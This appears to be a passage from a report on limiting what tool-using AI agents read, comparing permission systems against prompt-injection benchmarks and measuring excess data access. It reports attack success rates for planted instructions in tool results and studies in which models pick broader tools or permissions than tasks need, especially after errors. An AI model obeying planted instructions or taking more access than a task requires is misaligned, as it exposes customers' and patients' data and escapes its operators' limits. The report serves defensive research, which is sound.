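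Health-data rules cover reading more directly. In the United States, HIPAA's security rule requires hospitals and insurers to record and examine activity in systems that contain electronic health information, but largely lets them decide what the record contains. The federal certification programme for health-record software is more detailed and includes audit logging in its privacy and security criteria. In December 2025, the government proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 criteria. The final rule of 28 October 2026 removes only 14 and keeps the privacy and security criteria, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*.

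The regulation on the European Health Data Space gives patients a right to see who has accessed their electronic health data through the services that health professionals use, which data they accessed, and when. This information must remain available for at least three years after each access. The right applies from March 2029 for the first categories of data, such as patient summaries and prescriptions. If a hospital's agent is using a doctor's account by then, patients whose files it reads will be told that the doctor opened them.

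## How well do these controls work in tests, and what do they cost?

Tests of permission systems for agents usually measure how often an attack makes the agent do something its user did not ask for, and how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes. Neither figure measures how much data the agent read. The report agent could open every contract in the customer store to check one price and still score well on both measures, as long as its report was correct and went only to the head of support.

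### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes an enforcement point that issues a fresh capability token for each approved call. The token names the agent, the action, the resource and a declared intent, such as paying a bill. It expires after a set time and number of calls, which are 30 seconds and one call in the sample payment policy. Because the agent declares its own intent, the intent check only restricts it to a list of permitted purposes. AgentCap applies a stronger check to the source of a call's arguments. For example, it refuses a payment if the recipient appears only in text that the agent retrieved, and not in the user's request or another trusted source.

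They ran two models with and without AgentCap on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another benchmark with planted instructions:

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Net loss of ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3 of 97 |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7 of 97 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 6 of 51 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 3 of 51 |

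The paper reports losses of 3.1, 7.2, 11.7 and 5.9 percentage points, each of which corresponds to a small number of tasks. The zero results cover 949 and 1,054 attacks, but each comes from a single run with attacks that predate AgentCap. An attacker who knew the policy might do better.

The 33.2 per cent for GPT-5.4 without protection is surprisingly high, because the same model followed no planted instructions in the CaMeL and ELBA tests, even with the flow rules off. CaMeL and ELBA have other protections built in, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao switched off GPT-5.4's reasoning, so either difference might explain the gap. A company whose agent already resists most planted instructions would gain less from AgentCap than the table suggests, and its agent might still complete fewer tasks.

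The policies were written by hand from the tool definitions and descriptions of the users' tasks, then frozen before the evaluation so that they couldn't be tuned to the results. But a company has to write its policy before it knows what the tasks will be, so its policy may block more legitimate work than the benchmark shows. Some of the attacks that still succeeded with GPT-4o exploited gaps in the policies, such as an argument that no rule covered or a field that nobody had marked as untrusted.

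In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the policy instead, starting from the user's task, and can propose a change after each tool result. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the old and new policies. Progent applies a narrower policy at once, but a broader one needs approval. The attack success rate fell from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on another benchmark, ASB, even though the tests approved every expansion automatically. When a person reviewed the policies for AgentDojo, the rate on that benchmark fell to zero.

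The paper's overview calls a policy update an expansion if the new set of permitted calls is strictly larger, and a narrowing if the old policy already allowed every call in the new one. Some updates are neither. If the model replaces permission to open contract 4471 with permission to open contract 4472, for example, the new policy is the same size but covers different data. A safe implementation would require approval for any update that is not clearly a narrowing.

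Shi and colleagues report that agents remained about as useful with Progent. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, who built the rival system AgentCap, got a worse result for Progent when they ran it with GPT-4o. The agent completed 79 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks with neither system, 76 with AgentCap and 66 with Progent. Progent's generated policies often blocked legitimate calls because they allowed only the argument values that the model had expected. The test compares policies that people wrote for known tasks with policies that a model wrote as it went along, so it is better evidence of how much usefulness is lost when a model writes the policies than of which system has the better design.

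### Fewer tools, same data

Another approach is to give the agent fewer tools. OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running personal agents, offers at least 15 tools in every session, although summarising a document may take only one. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, 2026) presents AgentWarden, which tries to learn from its logs which tools each type of task needs. For summaries, it leaves four: one that reads files, one that fetches web pages and two that search the agent's memory.

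The score in the AgentWarden tests is the number of tools an agent used divided by the number it was offered. In a comparison on 100 tasks, the score was 0.078 without AgentWarden, 0.177 with hand-written rules in place of the learned policy, and 0.227 with the full system. But in tests under production conditions, both versions of the learned policy offered only memory search, whatever the task, and the software had to fall back on the hand-written rules. The score can reward this failure, because an agent offered a single tool gets a perfect 1.0 if it uses that tool.

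On AgentDojo, with the model DeepSeek-chat, AgentWarden reduced the attack success rate only slightly, from 90.3 to 88.9 per cent. Sidik and Rokach explain that AgentWarden controls tool calls, while the planted instructions arrive in tool results. AgentCap also controls only calls, but it checks whether a trusted source supports the recipient. Removing tools does not stop an attack that can use a tool the task needs.

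The score also doesn't measure how much data an agent reads. An agent that uses the file-reading tool once gets the same score as one that uses it 10,000 times. AgentWarden treats that tool as safe and skips the more thorough of its two checks, so it scrutinizes reads less than most other calls.

### Choosing more access than the task needs

Unused access is common even without agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis of several cloud platforms, in which accounts used only 1 per cent of their permissions.

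Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, calculated the smallest set of permissions for planned tasks in ten services, including Gmail and Slack, and asked five language models to do the same. For tasks that involved several services, GPT 5's choices allowed 12 per cent more operations than necessary on average, and Qwen3-30B's allowed more than twice as many. The researchers also found six connectors, the links between an assistant and a user's account, that requested too much. The interface of ChatGPT's Gmail connector offered only reading, but the connector requested permissions for 50 operations, including changing and deleting mail, when 32 would have been enough. ChatGPT's Dropbox connector could read information about collaborators that it did not need. The companies may have changed the connectors since these findings in December 2025.

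MiniScope calculates and enforces the smallest sufficient set of permissions, but it can't restrict access more finely than the service's own permissions allow. If a mail service has one permission for reading mail, even the smallest set that lets an agent read mail covers the whole mailbox.

Even agents with suitable narrow tools sometimes choose broad ones. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, gave eleven models 544 simulated tasks, each with three narrow tools and three broad ones. Any of these tools could complete the task, but the narrow ones returned a temporary error at first. In more than 30 per cent of their tasks, six of the models used a broad tool before they had tried all the narrow ones.

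Data over-exposure, one of the five categories, is close to excess reading. Its rate ranged from 1.0 per cent for Claude 4.6 Sonnet to 54.5 per cent for the small model Qwen3-8B, with GPT-5.2 at 10.1 per cent and DeepSeek-v3.2 at 38.4 per cent. These figures count tool choices, not records, so they do not show how much unnecessary data an agent would read in ordinary work.

Errors made agents more likely to choose broad tools. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. A brief database fault could therefore lead the report agent to fetch whole tickets when it needed only counts.

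Labelling tools with their privileges helps somewhat. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on eight models, labelling each tool with its class (read, write or administer) and a privilege score from 1 to 10. Premature use of broad tools fell by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant labels in the same format had no such effect. But on most models, the labels alone mainly delayed the use of broad tools until every narrow tool had failed once.

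Adding an instruction to use the least privilege worked better. In the best case, it raised the share of tasks completed without a broad tool from 18.8 to 51.1 per cent. That share is still only about half, so a company can't rely on the agent's judgement to limit its access. The tool labels are also partly a matter of opinion, as an independent rater chose the same class for only 82 per cent of 150 sampled tools.

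### Counting the records a task did not need

None of these measures counts excess reading directly. For the ticket report, a simple measure would be the share of records read that the report did not need. Let *R* be the set of records that the agent received and *N* the set that it needed. Then

excess reading = |*R* ∖ *N*| / |*R*|.

Suppose that finding October's worst cases requires all 400 complaints and three contracts. Three agents produce the same correct report and send it only to the head of support:

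| | Complaints read | Contracts read | Unneeded records | Excess reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 400 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| Agent B | 400 | 40 | 37 | 8% |
| Agent C | 400 | 4,000 | 3,997 | 91% |

A benchmark that scores completed tasks and unauthorised actions would give all three the same score. The audit records could supply *R* if they list individual records. Determining *N* takes more judgement. The 400 complaints count as needed even if the report mentions only ten of them, because the agent had to compare them all. If a separate program had already picked out the ten worst, the agent would need only 13 records, and A's excess would rise from zero to 97 per cent. The measure depends on both the tools the company provides and how the agent uses them.

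More than one set of records may also qualify as *N*. If two contracts contain the same price, the agent needs only one of them, and either is sufficient. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) describes a similar problem with permissions, where two can each be just sufficient for a task although neither includes the other. A test should therefore calculate the excess against each qualifying set and use the lowest result.

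The percentage of unneeded records should appear beside their number, broken down by classification label, because one unneeded record out of two gives 50 per cent, while 10,000 out of 100,000 gives only 10 per cent. The test should also show whether the agent finished the report, since an agent that read one relevant complaint and then stopped would get zero per cent, the best possible score.

Excess reading does not include data that an agent could have read but didn't. If agent A's grant covered all 4,000 contracts, it exposed 3,997 that the agent never opened. Zhou and Zhang therefore recommend that benchmarks measure unused permissions as well as the agent's actions. *CreepScope* (2026) measures how much access stays open after an agent has finished using it, since a system can check every call correctly and still leave a grant open for too long.

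### Delay, upkeep and approvals

Fixed rules take almost no time to check. In AgentCap, issuing and verifying a token takes about 0.15 milliseconds in total, or 6 milliseconds for a ticket report with forty calls. AgentWarden, which sends some calls to a language model, added an average of 340 milliseconds per call on AgentDojo, which would add almost 14 seconds over forty calls. In MiniScope's tests with several services, a request took 4.91 seconds without controls, 5.23 with MiniScope's calculation and 20.5 when a language model chose the permissions. The model also cost an extra $0.063 per request. For a monthly report, even the slowest of these is acceptable. But none of these figures includes time spent waiting for a person, which could easily be hours.

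Policies take work to write and are easy to get wrong. AgentCap includes a program that checks a policy before use. In a customer-service policy with only eight capabilities, it found that no agent could use the capability for deleting customers, because two rules contradicted each other. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave automatic policy writing to future work, so someone has to revise the rules by hand whenever a tool or task changes.

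Mistaken refusals are another drawback. In a test with 500 tasks, AgentWarden blocked 117 calls, about 22 of which were harmless attempts to write a file. In AgentCap, one refusal can lead to others because it lowers the agent's trust score. The score starts at 0.8 by default, the minimum the sample payment rule requires. One refusal reduces it by 30 per cent to 0.56, and each normal call then closes 1 per cent of the gap to 1, so the agent would need 79 normal calls before it could make a payment again. After three refusals in a row, AgentCap isolates the agent.

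A score like this may suit payments, but it would penalise an agent for searching. An agent looking for the right contract will sometimes request one it isn't allowed to open, and three such requests could stop its work on the report. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising limited exploration first, so the agent can find out what it needs before it asks for more access. For contracts, this could mean letting it list the files but not open them.

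Approvals require work from users. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of requests to a Gmail agent and found that 18 to 60 per cent would need a confirmation, depending on the type of user. That would mean 90 to 300 interruptions per 500 requests. The users were also simulated, one of them by a language model. Another user always approved read-only permissions permanently, which reduced interruptions but let the agent keep reading everything those permissions covered.

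In Progent, only 6 per cent of policy updates needed approval. At that rate, if the model proposed an update after each of the report's forty calls, someone would have to approve two or three, which seems manageable.

Neither figure measures approval fatigue, the tendency to approve requests without reading them. Zhu and colleagues kept their permissions fairly coarse because they feared it, but they did not test this choice on people. The zero attack rate with Progent's human reviewer shows what careful review can achieve, but it doesn't show whether someone would stay that careful after many requests in a day.

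Software can ask users fewer questions by reusing their earlier answers. Zhou and Zhang describe one system that learns from people's choices to predict which data they would share. Another, Janus, first applies a user's saved rules, then passes the remaining calls to an assistant, which can ask the user. Prediction is reasonable for a personal assistant that handles its user's own calendar and mail. It suits the ticket report less well, because that data concerns customers, not the head of support. Zhou and Zhang also suggest letting one approval cover several calls within the same scope, which would work in both cases.

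### Strict limits on every read, or checks at release?

The alternative to strict default deny is to let the report agent read low-risk data freely and to check what it sends out.

Evidence supports the strict approach. Agents and connector developers often choose broader access than they need. The check takes a fraction of a millisecond. Release checks run after the provider of a rented model already has the data, and they depend on labels that may be wrong.

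The argument for letting agents read freely is that refusals and approvals have clear drawbacks, while the benefit of restricting reads is largely unmeasured. Attacks succeeded less often with AgentCap and Progent, but the benchmarks count harmful actions, so the results don't show how much any limits on reading contributed. AgentCap's sample payment rule even requires the agent to hold a token for reading the account balance before it can pay. But release checks also reduce the number of tasks agents complete, as tests of FIDES and CaMeL showed, and label creep reduces it further.

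For the least sensitive data, the two approaches can be almost the same in practice. A standing grant for all public manuals satisfies default deny and never interrupts anyone. For passwords and medical records, the possible harm justifies strict limits even without better evidence. The main disagreement is about data between these extremes, such as ordinary complaints and contracts.

A company could test this on its own past data by having the agent write the same twelve monthly reports with narrow read grants, with broad read access plus release checks, and with narrow grants plus release checks. It could then compare the number of adequate reports, the amount of excess reading and any data that reached the wrong person. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) would also measure wrongful refusals, the burden on users, delay and whether the audit record survives intact.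 If narrow grants sharply reduced excess reading but resulted in one fewer adequate report out of twelve, the company would have to decide whether the reduction was worth it.
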